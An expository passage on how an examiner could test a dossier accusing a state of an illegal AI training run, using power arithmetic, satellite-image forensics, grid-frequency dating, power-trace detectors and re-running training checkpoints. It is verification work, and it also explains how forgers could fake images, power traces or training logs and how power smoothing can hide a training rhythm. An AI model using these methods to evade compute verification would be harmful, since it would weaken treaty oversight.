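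The leak seems to have harmed the case against Iran. According to Ynetnews, Western diplomats told the Guardian that it might have compromised the agency's investigation. An examiner who finds an error this large in an AI dossier should first check whether changing one label fixes it. Changing a label could not explain a gap between 6 MW and 14 MW. The examiner should then ask someone other than the accuser for the underlying data.

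### How much a consistent dossier proves

A competent forger can do all the calculations in this section. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten genuine dossiers and eight in ten competent forgeries would pass these checks. Passing would then be almost no evidence that a dossier is genuine. A competent forgery would be only twice as likely to fail as a genuine dossier, because real engineers also mislabel columns and copy old figures into new reports.

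Close agreement can be a warning sign. If State A's log averaged exactly 18 MW, it would match the manufacturer's ratings better than most real sites do, and the examiner should ask whether someone calculated it from those ratings. The examiner should also ask whether figures that agree come from the same source. For example, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to allow for the rest of the server. For a 700-watt H100, this gives 1,274 watts, within a watt of the figure from Patel and colleagues. The match confirms very little, because both figures are based on the specifications of the same Nvidia server.

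The check is much stronger if someone outside the dispute has measured one of the quantities. If State A supplies every figure, it can adjust the utilisation or the overhead until everything fits. Suppose the grid company's meter shows an average of 14 MW over the 90 days. At the measured power levels, the site could have run about 8,700 to 11,800 H100s, which is consistent with State A's figure of 10,000. If the meter shows 2 MW, the figure must be wrong, because 10,000 chips would have drawn more than that even when idle. The comparison works only if State A had no access to the meter readings when it assembled the dossier. Otherwise, it could have chosen the number of chips to match them.

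Even a trustworthy meter can't rule out a smaller violation. About 325 H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days using some 0.5 MW, which could be hidden by ordinary fluctuations in a large lawful site's power use. State B would have to show that its chips didn't have enough unaccounted time for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre registers what its chips have done, lets a verifier check the register, and shows that too few chip-hours remain. Ten thousand H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and at 40 percent utilisation about 700,000 chip-hours would be enough to reach the limit. State B would therefore have to account for nearly 97 percent of its chips' time, which it can't do from electricity bills.

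## Satellite images of a data centre

The examiner can probably test the satellite image sooner than the other exhibits, because other satellites have photographed the same ground many times and their operators keep the pictures. Suppose State A's image shows a large building with a warm roof, and State A says a commercial satellite took it on 15 April, halfway through the alleged run.

### What a data centre looks like from above

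From above, a data centre looks like a warehouse with an unusual amount of electrical and cooling equipment around it. A substation with large transformers stands to one side, and rows of fans or chillers cover the roof or line the walls.

Satellite images can also show when a building was constructed. Builders take many months to clear the ground, lay foundations, put up a frame, close the roof and bring in transformers and cooling units. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land about every five days, and anyone can download the images. Each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres. State A's figures imply a building of 2,600 to 10,000 square metres, which would fill 26 to 100 pixels. That is enough to date the clearing of the ground and the closing of the roof, but not to count chillers.

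A forger can fake one picture by altering one file, but faking the data centre's whole image history would require placing dozens of false images in the archives of several companies and space agencies, each with the right season, shadows and viewing angle. The false images would also have to match copies that customers had already downloaded.

If State B has a data centre on the site, a genuine image history will confirm that the data centre exists, which State B may never have denied. The history is more useful when it contradicts the dossier. For example, if it shows that the substation had no transformers until June, State A would have to explain what powered 10,000 chips from 1 March.

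Heat is harder to interpret. The American Landsat satellites measure it in pixels about 100 metres wide, so the building might fit into one. Fourteen megawatts spread over a pixel that size is 1,400 watts per square metre, more than full sunlight delivers, but the cooling fans carry most of this heat away in warm air, which a thermal camera hardly registers. By day, the sun also warms the roof. Sharper commercial images taken at night would be better evidence. A roof much warmer than those of nearby warehouses before dawn suggests that equipment is running inside.

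### Finding the picture behind the picture

The quickest check is to search for an older image that a forger could have worked from, which can take minutes. A case from the war between Iran and the US and Israel shows how much this search can reveal, though it concerned bomb damage and applies to AI only by analogy.

Around the start of March 2026, in the first days of the war, the Tehran Times, an English-language daily close to the Iranian state, posted two pictures on X. It said they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), the post drew more than 950,000 views. The "before" picture showed a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, and matched a Google Earth image of 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles.

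The news agency AFP reported that the manipulated picture also had a row of cars parked exactly as in the genuine older one. Cars come and go, so this is very strong evidence that someone made the "after" picture from the old image. Summers noticed buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" picture that were missing from the "before" one (*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, 2026). Google's detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark Google adds to pictures its AI makes, indicated that Google AI had generated "all or part" of the image.

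The place, the date and the damage in the picture were therefore all false. Yet Iran had attacked both bases. Summers cites an Al Jazeera report that two ballistic missiles hit Al Udeid, the base in Qatar. Genuine satellite images showed damage to the base in Bahrain, including the white dome visible in the fake, although the details differed. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the forgery that either base was unharmed. Likewise, if State A's image is fake, the examiner should discard it and keep investigating the site.

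Finding Google's watermark is strong evidence that Google's AI processed the picture, but someone could have used the AI only to sharpen a genuine photograph. Not finding the watermark proves very little, because other companies' generators don't add it.

### Archived images and shadows

The next check is to compare State A's image with archived images of the same coordinates, which takes an hour or two. Roads, trees, roof fittings and neighbouring buildings should match those in images from shortly before and after 15 April. If State A's image shows a shed that had disappeared from all the other images two years earlier, State A's image is old or altered.

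The examiner should take comparison images from the providers' own archives, not from screenshots. On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth for creating AI-generated satellite images of any place. Google withdrew it the next day, but *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (NPR, 2026) reports that NPR journalists had easily used it to make pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo, made with the same tool, beside a real one.

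Shadows in an image give a rough estimate of the date it was taken. The length of a shadow on level ground is the height of the object divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, and that angle depends on the latitude, the date and the time of day. Suppose State B's site lies at 40 degrees north and State A gives the time as 10:30 solar time. On 15 April the sun should be about 53 degrees above the horizon, so a 20-metre wall should cast a shadow of about 15 metres. On 15 January the sun would be at 25 degrees and the shadow would be about 42 metres long. A one-metre error in measuring the shadow would shift the estimated date in April by about a week.

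Comparing the shadows in an image with the sun's position on the claimed date can expose an image from the wrong season, but not one from the wrong year, because the sun follows almost the same path every April. An image from late August could also pass as one from April, since the sun's path is much the same. Separately, if the shadows of the cooling units point in a different direction from the building's shadow, someone has probably added the units.

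### The provider's original file

If the image passes these tests, the examiner asks the company that took it for the original file and the acquisition record, which may take days. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, established companies supply a record of the sensor, the date and time, the exact location and everyone who handled the image between order and delivery.

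A forger can overlook technical details, such as whether a satellite takes colour pictures. On 28 February 2026, a colour picture of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base appeared on X under the name of MizarVision, a Chinese company. It closely resembled an image that the American company Vantor had released that day from its WorldView-1 satellite, which takes only black-and-white pictures. Vantor concluded that someone had coloured its image with AI. SpaceNews attributed the post to MizarVision, but DW reports that the company has called every X account in its name an impostor. The examiner therefore has to check who published an image as well as who took it.

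Investigators can also check whether the satellite was in position to take the image. Tracking services publish sets of numbers, called two-line elements, from which anyone can calculate where a satellite was at a given moment. If the satellite that State A names was over another continent at the stated time, the image or its label is false. A careful forger could look up the time of a real pass, so a match is much weaker evidence that the image is genuine. A stronger test is to ask the company whether its archive contains an image from that pass and whether the file matches State A's copy.

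Even a company's copy may have been altered. The Federation of American Scientists says it once bought an image of Volkel Air Base from a Dutch company and found that it had been doctored. If the picture came from State A's own spy satellite, no company can confirm it, so the examiner has to look for other satellites that photographed the same place.

### Other satellites and new images

Dozens of satellites may have passed over State B's site during the 90 days, and searching their archives can take anywhere from hours to weeks. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January 2026, pictures of a burning terminal spread online. Vantor had photographed the airport the same day, and its image showed that the pictures were false. A Vantor director told SpaceNews that they showed a different airport.

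Coarse satellite images can help to test sharp ones. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged buildings and items of equipment on American bases in the Gulf. The newspaper located 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against coarser Sentinel-2 images. Iran had an obvious interest in exaggerating the damage, but its images were still useful once they could be compared with independent ones. An examiner can treat State A's image in the same way. Sentinel-2 might confirm the building, the car park and the date of a new access road, but the cooling units would be too small to check.

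Ordering a new image is usually the slowest check, because the satellite has to pass over at a suitable angle and the sky has to be clear. Radar works through cloud, but radar images are harder to interpret. A new image can show whether the substation and cooling units in State A's picture exist now, though not what happened in April. If they don't exist, earlier images may show whether State B removed them.

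### When providers hold images back

The examiner may not get the images on time. In March 2026 Planet Labs, a Californian company that journalists and researchers rely on, delayed its sharpest images of the war zone by 96 hours, then extended the delay to 14 days (Al-Monitor, 2026). Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases. Both companies said they weren't acting on government orders, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The restrictions made it harder to establish what had happened at the bases, but researchers could still trace the Tehran Times picture because its source was a year-old image in a public archive.

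The restrictions tightened in April, when Planet began withholding images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely after the US government asked all satellite image providers to do so (Shakil 2026). Planet lifted its restrictions in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). By the end of November it was again limiting images of the Middle East at Washington's request, including images of Gaza and southern Lebanon that help people assess harm to civilians (Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026)).

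Governments had a serious reason for these restrictions, since they feared that Iran would use the images to target American forces. But a government could use the same power to obstruct an examiner. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) notes that the US government is the satellite companies' main customer. If State A had similar influence over the providers, it could make its accusation while they withheld the images that would refute it.

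In July the European Union agreed to delay the release of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of the Gulf by 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). An examiner could easily wait that long, but a 14-day delay would be longer than the five days that State B has to answer under the draft treaty.

The best protection is to use providers in several countries. NEWSru.co.il quotes the American space-commerce official Kevin O'Connell as saying that China could easily supply images of the areas that US companies withhold. If the dispute is between the United States and China, the examiner would also want a provider from a third country. A treaty could also require companies to give the examiner images that they withhold from the public.

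### Software that detects synthetic images

Examiners shouldn't rely heavily on detection software yet, although it can give an answer in seconds. One such tool, Verisat, described by the European Space Agency, returns a confidence score and highlights suspicious areas of an image.

High scores in published tests can mislead because many of the fakes were easy to detect. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, found blurred textures, warped features and even website logos in the images researchers had been using. A larger test from the same American laboratory, Oak Ridge, gives a better idea of current performance. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, trained five detectors on genuine satellite and aerial images and on the output of five image generators, then tested them on images from three other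 generators and on genuine images from three other collections.

The two best of the five detectors were right 99 percent of the time on familiar kinds of image. On unfamiliar kinds, the five detectors missed between 17 and 28 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged between 7 and 46 percent of the genuine images. The detector that missed the fewest fakes also wrongly flagged the most genuine images.

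The detectors did worst with RSPaint, a model that redraws a scene with something new in it, and missed 42 to 70 percent of its pictures. Examiners should expect this kind of fake, because a forger who wants to incriminate a real site would probably start from a real picture of it.

The detector that raised the fewest false alarms flagged 72 percent of the unfamiliar fakes and 7 percent of the genuine images. It was about ten times as likely to flag one of these fakes as a genuine image, so a flag would justify a closer look. But it passed 70 percent of the RSPaint scenes and 93 percent of the genuine images, so a clean result would give the examiner almost no information about whether someone had edited State A's picture in this way.

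The genuine images that were hardest to recognise as real included cloudy, low-contrast and black-and-white images, as well as landscapes with few features. A genuine black-and-white image of a lone data centre in a desert could therefore trigger a false alarm.

Other software tries to mark which part of a picture someone has altered. Researchers score it from 0 to 1, and it scores high only if it finds most of the altered pixels and marks few others. One such program, TruFor, scored 0.95 on the older collection of fakes that Arndt and colleagues had trained it on, but 0.27 on their new one. After training on the new collection, it scored 0.80 there. It did worst, at 0.64, on objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture. Copied cooling units on a roof are also hard to spot by eye because real ones look alike, so the examiner should check the number of units against another company's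 image.

Detectors also need the original file. Geoawesome, a website about mapping technology, points out that cropping, recompression and screenshots remove many of the traces that detectors rely on.

### Signed images

A digital signature could settle some of these questions immediately. The main standard for signing pictures is Content Credentials, from the industry body C2PA. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares a credential to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file. The credential can record who made the picture, whether they used AI and what edits followed.

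Few pictures have C2PA content credentials. By July 2026, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, had found them in 15 of the 6,845 images it surveyed, or 0.22 percent (*C2PA content credentials*, 2026). The survey wasn't specific to satellite pictures, but it suggests that an examiner shouldn't treat a missing credential as suspicious.

C2PA (2025) states that a valid credential shows only that the recorded information is properly formed and free from tampering, not that it is true. If State A signs its own picture, the signature shows that State A stands by the file. A satellite company's signature is stronger evidence, particularly if the company signed the picture soon after the satellite took it, before anyone had accused State B. Companies could get much of the same benefit by lodging a hash of every new image with a neutral party. A government could still pressure a company into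 withholding an image, but the company couldn't alter it unnoticed.

### What the chips are computing

Suppose State A's image passes every test and shows State B's data centre on 15 April, with a working substation and warm chillers. The examiner can accept the place, the date and the integrity of the file, and can probably accept that the computers were running, but the image doesn't show that they were training a model.

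Even many genuine satellite images could not show whether State B had crossed the limit of 10^24 FLOP. The roof and the chillers would look the same if the chips were serving a lawful model to users. Training causes rapid power swings, but images can't reveal them because a satellite records a brief moment and may not return for days. The examiner also can't tell how many chips are inside, since operators often build a hall and install its cooling long before they fill it.

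The examiner can still use the image to find better evidence. Following the power lines from the substation to the grid can often show which company supplies the site and how many grid connections it has. State A's power log should account for all of these connections.

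## Electricity records

State A's power log is easier to test once the examiner knows which company supplies the site and through how many connections, because someone outside the dispute has usually measured the same electricity. Simple arithmetic has already ruled out the 6 MW log. Suppose State A had instead supplied a log averaging 18 MW, the rated demand of 10,000 H100s and their building.

### Bills, meter readings and waveforms

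The examiner can learn more from a record that divides time more finely. A bill gives one total per month, while an interval meter stores the average power over each 15 minutes or half hour. A waveform recorder samples the voltage and current thousands of times a second, fast enough to trace each cycle of the alternating supply. A phasor measurement unit condenses that waveform into 30 or 60 readings a second.

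| Record | Amount of data for 90 days | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bills | 3 totals | How much energy the site used |
| Interval meter, every 15 minutes | 8,640 readings | When the load started and stopped, and whether it followed the time of day |
| Phasor measurement unit, 30 readings a second | 233 million readings | Grid frequency, voltage dips and the rhythm of training |
| Waveform recorder, 4,800 samples a second | 37 billion samples per channel | The same, plus the shape of each wave |

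A waveform recording of the whole run would be enormous. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, samples 4,800 times a second at some substations but reduces the data to 30 readings a second for long-term study. If State A offers 90 days of raw waveforms, the examiner should ask who stored them and why. An excerpt of a few hours would be more believable.

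Bills are the easiest of these records to confirm, since the electricity company has its own ledger and a bank has the payments. At 18 MW the three bills should add up to 39 GWh. But even genuine bills reveal little about how much computation took place, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the number format, the values it multiplies and its voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared computation a known total of energy could leave room for. With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116 percent of everything the chips could have computed in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips work faster in simpler formats.)

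That worst case combines extremes that might never occur together, but even a specific schedule with matching energy use left room for at least 41 percent. The figure fell to 5.9 percent only under much tighter conditions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work at a known setting. Someone examining a finished run could seldom do this. State A could therefore attach an invented training run to a genuine electricity bill, and the bill alone would not disprove it.

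Interval readings show when a site used power. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) describes training jobs as running at peak load for days or weeks, and inference as intermittent work that follows users' requests. If the readings climb to 18 MW on 1 March and stay there day and night until 29 May, training is a better explanation than a chatbot, although a lawful model processing a huge batch of documents could look similar. Readings from a training run should also show interruptions, because chips fail and engineers restart the run. A half-hour stop would leave a visible dip, so ninety days without one would be surprising.

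### Dating a recording by the grid's frequency

The large generators on a connected grid turn in step, at a rate that gives the supply a frequency of about 50 or 60 Hz. When demand exceeds the power being generated, the generators slow down slightly, and when demand falls below it, they speed up. The frequency therefore varies all day, usually by a few hundredths of a hertz. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) notes that the fluctuations are similar throughout a grid. Forensic examiners use these fluctuations to date sound recordings, which often contain a faint mains hum. A recording of the supply voltage contains them at full strength.

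Suppose State A supplies an hour of voltage waveform from the site, dated 15 April, 10:00 to 11:00. The examiner's software first cuts the hour into one-second pieces and measures how quickly the wave repeats in each. This gives 3,600 values, such as 49.982, 49.985 and 49.991 Hz.

The examiner then needs an archive of the grid's frequency, which the grid operator or a forensic laboratory may have. The software slides the list of values along the archive and calculates the average squared difference at each starting point k:

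E(k) = (1/n) × Σ (f_i − r_(i+k))²

The f values are the n measurements from the recording, and the r values come from the archive. E should be smallest when k is the true starting time. The date passes the test if the minimum falls at 10:00 on 15 April, but is wrong if the minimum falls on a night in November. If nothing in the archive matches closely, the recording may come from another grid or be fabricated, though a faulty clock in the recorder can also prevent a match.

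Large disturbances make the match easier. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz after data centres drawing about 1,500 MW dropped off the grid in Virginia in July 2024, and at 60.092 Hz after a bigger loss in 2026. A recording made anywhere on that grid during either event should contain the same peak.

The last step is to look for edits. The phase of the wave, meaning its position within the current cycle, advances smoothly. If somebody cuts 2.005 seconds from a 50 Hz recording, 100 and a quarter cycles disappear and the phase jumps by 90 degrees at the join. *Digital Audio Tampering Detection Based on ENF Spatio-temporal Features Representation Learning* (2022) describes earlier software that searches for such jumps automatically, and proposes a neural network that also learns how the signal changes over time. Even if the phase lined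 up at the join, everything after the cut would be offset from the archive by about two seconds. A grid fault can also cause a phase jump, so the examiner should check whether other nearby recorders picked one up at the same moment.

None of this works on an ordinary power log, because average kilowatts, even recorded every second, don't preserve the waveform. The examiner needs either the waveform or frequency readings made from it. A short excerpt is also risky, because a few minutes of one day can resemble a few minutes of another.

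The more serious limit in a framing case is that the whole grid shares the same frequency pattern. Anyone with a recorder plugged into a socket in State B on 15 April could have captured it, and a forger could copy it into an invented recording. In 2012 Chuang, Garg and Wu studied how the pattern in a recording could be removed or replaced, and how to detect the change. Later work, such as the 2022 neural network, still concentrates on sound, and its results may not carry over to power measurements. A match therefore shows only that the recording's maker had access to the right frequency data, though a mismatch is strong evidence against State A's recording.

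### Voltage dips and neighbours

Voltage varies much more from place to place than frequency does. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit, the voltage drops for a fraction of a second, most deeply near the fault. The grid company's equipment records the time, and a factory on the same line may have its own record of the dip. State A's recording should show each dip at the right moment and with a plausible depth. A forger would need measurements from close to the site to reproduce these dips correctly.

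Nearby electricity users can also affect the voltage recorded at a site. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, analysed three hours of voltage readings from a data centre in Dominion's territory and found about 15 minutes of unusual fluctuations, which they attributed to a nearby electric arc furnace. If there is a steelworks near State B's site, the examiner can compare the steelworks' furnace log with State A's recording.

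The data centre's reaction to a dip is a weaker test. Backup equipment may switch the computers to batteries and then to generators, so the site stops drawing power from the grid. The 2024 loss of load in Virginia happened this way after one line fault and repeated attempts to restore the line, and the load did not return for hours. If a similar fault occurred near State B's site and State A's log shows a steady 18 MW throughout, State A should explain why.

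An unexpected change in power after a voltage dip may have a good explanation, because these reactions are hard to predict. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a site that dropped about a fifth of its load when the voltage fell to 72 percent of normal for 67 milliseconds, then dropped all of it in a milder dip to 75 percent that lasted 75 milliseconds. Another site went through four dips without reducing its load at all, because its equipment counted them differently. The examiner should require the voltage dips to match but allow for almost any power response.

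### Why training has a rhythm

Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second. The chips all calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, then use less while they exchange results and wait for the slowest chip. Ko and Zhu put the usual rate at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, with calculation taking 55 to 80 percent of each cycle and power use falling by about 30 percent during the exchange.

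Computing equipment would account for about 14 of State A's 18 MW, so a 30 percent drop would be a swing of about 4 MW. The swing could be larger. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by 80 percent almost instantly, which would be 11 MW across the whole site. Inference usually causes smaller swings because fewer servers are synchronized (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026, *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*).

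An examiner with readings at least twice a second can search for this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that splits five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates in each piece at frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then traces the path of strong fluctuations through all the pieces with the fewest jumps in frequency, because a real run's rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down. The detector raises an alarm if the path's average strength exceeds a threshold.

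The detector found at least 96 percent of large training runs that operators made no attempt to hide, while falsely flagging 1 percent of power traces without such a run. This result held when each reading averaged the power over half a second or less. When the meter took one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

All of these traces were simulated. The training runs follow Ko and Zhu's model, which draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the simulated inference themselves and had not checked it against real traces. The false-alarm rate at a working data centre could be quite different.

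Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent matters if the accuser chooses the excerpt. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a lawful site would produce about three false alarms a day, and State A could submit only the records from one of those periods. The examiner should ask for records covering whole days. Kimpson and colleagues ran a stricter test that combined the results for each day, and it raised a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

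Some lawful loads could keep triggering the detector however long the examiner watched. A model that processes documents in large batches may repeat the same cycle of calculation and data transfer, and so may servers that only process users' prompts. On a single A100, the chip's power control produced a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, though this should matter less across thousands of unsynchronized chips. If the readings come from a substation, another customer may be causing the oscillation. In May 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause this kind of oscillation.

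The detector also can't show that a trace is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test loads that imitate training, because an operator hiding a run has no reason to imitate one. But a state that wants to frame another does have a reason. The detector responds to simulated traces, so a file can contain the rhythm it looks for without coming from a data centre.

### The 0.40 Hz cycle in Virginia

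Dominion's records show the rhythm on a real grid. After a line failed in July 2025, another line began to carry swings of 10 to 15 MW, which set off overload alarms. Operators suspected that the grid had become unstable. Mishra and colleagues examined longer records and traced the swings to a 0.40 Hz cycle at a data centre rated at 100 MW. The cycle was present before the line failed, and the failure had only concentrated it on one line. The later Dominion paper identifies the site as an AI training load.

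The rhythm changed over time. It was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024, and the 0.40 Hz cycle appeared only about a year after the site started up. The most common rate was 0.2 Hz, and each pattern lasted at least several days. A perfectly regular 90-day cycle in State A's trace should make the examiner suspicious, although a single run with fixed settings might be steadier than a site that handles many jobs.

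The fluctuations in power should also match the timing in State A's training log. If the log has a step every 2.5 seconds, the power should fluctuate at 0.4 Hz or a simple multiple of it, and the fluctuation should stop whenever the log records a restart. A forger who took the power trace from one source and wrote the training log separately could easily fail to make the two match.

### Probes on the chips

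Instruments closer to the chips can identify training much more reliably. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work, with 97 percent accuracy on models new to it. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reached similar accuracy with the chips' own readings, which an operator can falsify.

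*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested software that was given reference recordings of permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. But when the reference recordings left out idle time, its alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. If State A supplied the reference recordings, it could make some lawful work look prohibited by leaving that work out of them.

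State A could offer probe recordings of a training run only if somebody had installed probes at State B's site before the run ended, and the examiner would want to know who had access to the probes. The recordings would also cover only individual chips, so State A would have to show that they were representative of the thousands of others.

### Flat and copied traces

If State A's second-by-second trace is almost flat at 18 MW, it doesn't look like ordinary training, which makes power draw rise and fall. A forger who knew only the average power could easily leave out these swings. But a genuine trace may also be flat, because power-smoothing equipment can remove the swings before they reach the meter.

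Jensen and colleagues built one such system, which combines electrical filters with a battery at each rack. When the rack's power dropped suddenly by 80 percent, the power drawn from the supply fell gradually, over 30 seconds or more. They tested a prototype rated at 10 kW, far less than a data centre uses. Other systems use capacitors in the rack or a large battery at the substation.

Operators have lawful reasons to install smoothing equipment, since rapid power swings can damage generators. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, limits a large customer's power fluctuations to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz. State B's site would probably meet that limit without smoothing if its power swung by 4 MW, but perhaps not if it swung by 11 MW. The examiner therefore can't infer from the equipment that State B was hiding something.

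The examiner should find out whether the site had a battery or other equipment to smooth its power draw, and where the meter was. A strong training rhythm at the grid connection is suspicious if the site had equipment that should have removed the swings. A meter between the battery and the chips would still record the rhythm, as would one on the battery itself, which charges and discharges in time with the training. If the site had no smoothing equipment, a flat trace contradicts the claim of ordinary training.

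Copied data shows up as exact repeats, because real power readings contain small random variations and two days should never match exactly. The examiner can compare each hour of the log with every other hour, and with traces that researchers or other data centres have published. If any two readings have a one in a hundred chance of agreeing by coincidence, and the readings vary independently, the chance that ten in a row agree is one in 10^20. A long exact repeat is therefore almost certainly copied, but the operator's own software may have copied it to fill a gap when a meter failed. In that case, the operator should have a record of the failure.

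### The balance test

An 18 MW load can't exist only in one log. The electricity has to arrive from somewhere, so the power entering a substation must equal the power its customers take plus the losses in its equipment:

site power = power into the substation − power to other customers − losses

Suppose the substation that serves State B's site took in 61 MW between 10:00 and 10:15 on 15 April. If the other customers' meters add up to 42 MW and losses were 1 MW, 18 MW remains for the site, which is what State A claims. If the substation took in only 46 MW, at most about 3 MW remains, and State A's log is wrong unless the site had another supply. Meter errors of a percent or so wouldn't change either conclusion.

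The examiner can repeat the calculation for thousands of intervals. A forger might match the average but is unlikely to know how much electricity the bakery and the hospital on the same substation used in each 15-minute interval. The examiner must again include every connection. Dominion's data centre normally split its load equally between two connections, but for a time in July 2025 it moved the load from one to the other.

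The same check works on energy. If the local electricity company bought 1,250 GWh over the three months, the alleged 39 GWh would be about 3 percent of it. The company's sales records should include that amount. If they don't, its losses should appear to rise by 3 percentage points. In a country that uses 50,000 MW, however, 18 MW is less than 0.04 percent of demand, too little to notice in national totals.

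The swing also weakens with distance from the site. In Virginia, the 0.40 Hz swing was clear on the line supplying the area, but it split among several lines and transformers at the next large substation, and the generators at the nearest power station showed no response. The examiner should therefore look for a 4 MW swing on the lines closest to the site.

If State A had access to the electricity company's computers, it could alter the substation's total to match its log. But the line that feeds the substation has a meter at its other end, often run by a different company, and that meter's reading would be about 15 MW too low to match. To make the records agree, State A would have to keep altering readings further up the grid.

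State A could avoid the test by claiming that the site generated its own electricity. It would then have to explain where the fuel came from and why the power log it supplied looks like one from a grid meter. If State B is guilty and owned the electricity company, it could falsify the totals to clear itself, so the examiner should compare them with bills that other customers have kept. If all the records agree, State B had an 18 MW load at the site, but that could still have been a lawful data centre.

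## Compute logs and training records

Electricity records can show that State B's site drew 18 MW, but State A needs records from the training software to show what the site's computers were calculating. The dossier contains a training log. State A might later add a log from the job scheduler or, if it claims a very good source, the whole training transcript.

### What each record contains

A scheduler assigns a data centre's machines to users' jobs. Its log lists each job with the account that submitted it, the machines it ran on, when it started and stopped, and whether it finished or crashed. Machines fail often in a cluster of 1,250 servers, so a single unbroken 90-day job would be odd. A real run of that length would probably appear as a chain of jobs, each resuming from the last checkpoint.

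At each step of a run, the training software logs the step number, the loss, the time taken and the learning rate, which controls how far the step moves the weights. A plot of the loss against the step number is called a loss curve, and a real one usually has a few spikes. If State A's run took a step every 2.5 seconds, it should have had about 3.1 million steps. For a model with 400 billion weights, a run of this size implies 13 trillion word fragments in total, so each step should have used about 4 million.

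An agent could carry the text log out on a memory stick, but a training transcript would be too large. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the transcript includes the training data and code as well as the settings and checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of State A's model would take 800 gigabytes, and a thousand would take 800 terabytes.

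A plain text log proves almost nothing by itself, because anyone can write one. The examiner can check whether the steps add up to the claimed total and whether the restarts match the scheduler log and the power trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests checking whether the checkpoints perform as well as predicted by scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training. But these formulas are public, so a competent forger can satisfy them too.

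Software is no better at spotting invented training records. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors, giving them 15 or 16 statistics for every training step, far more than a loss curve contains. Some of the runs included invented figures that imitated genuine ones. Each detector rated these runs as more suspicious than honest ones at most 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The models were tiny, with at most about 500,000 weights, but copied figures from a large model would presumably look just as genuine.

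### Re-running part of the training

A transcript can be much stronger evidence because the examiner can repeat part of the calculation. The examiner loads one checkpoint onto trusted chips, feeds in the same data in the same order with the same settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Let W_(i−1) and W_i be the two checkpoints in the transcript, and let Ŵ_i be the examiner's own result. The distance between two sets of weights, written ‖ ‖, is the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

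e_i = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [½ (‖Ŵ_i − W_(i−1)‖ + ‖W_i − W_(i−1)‖)]

and accept the interval if e_i is below a tolerance ε. The bottom of the fraction is the average distance that the weights moved, since an error of 0.1 is trivial if they moved by 100 and serious if they moved by 0.2. Suppose that both versions moved by 10 units and ended 0.1 apart. Then e_i is 0.01. If somebody had made up the second checkpoint, and it lay in a direction at right angles to the true one, the two would end about 14 apart and e_i would be 1.4.

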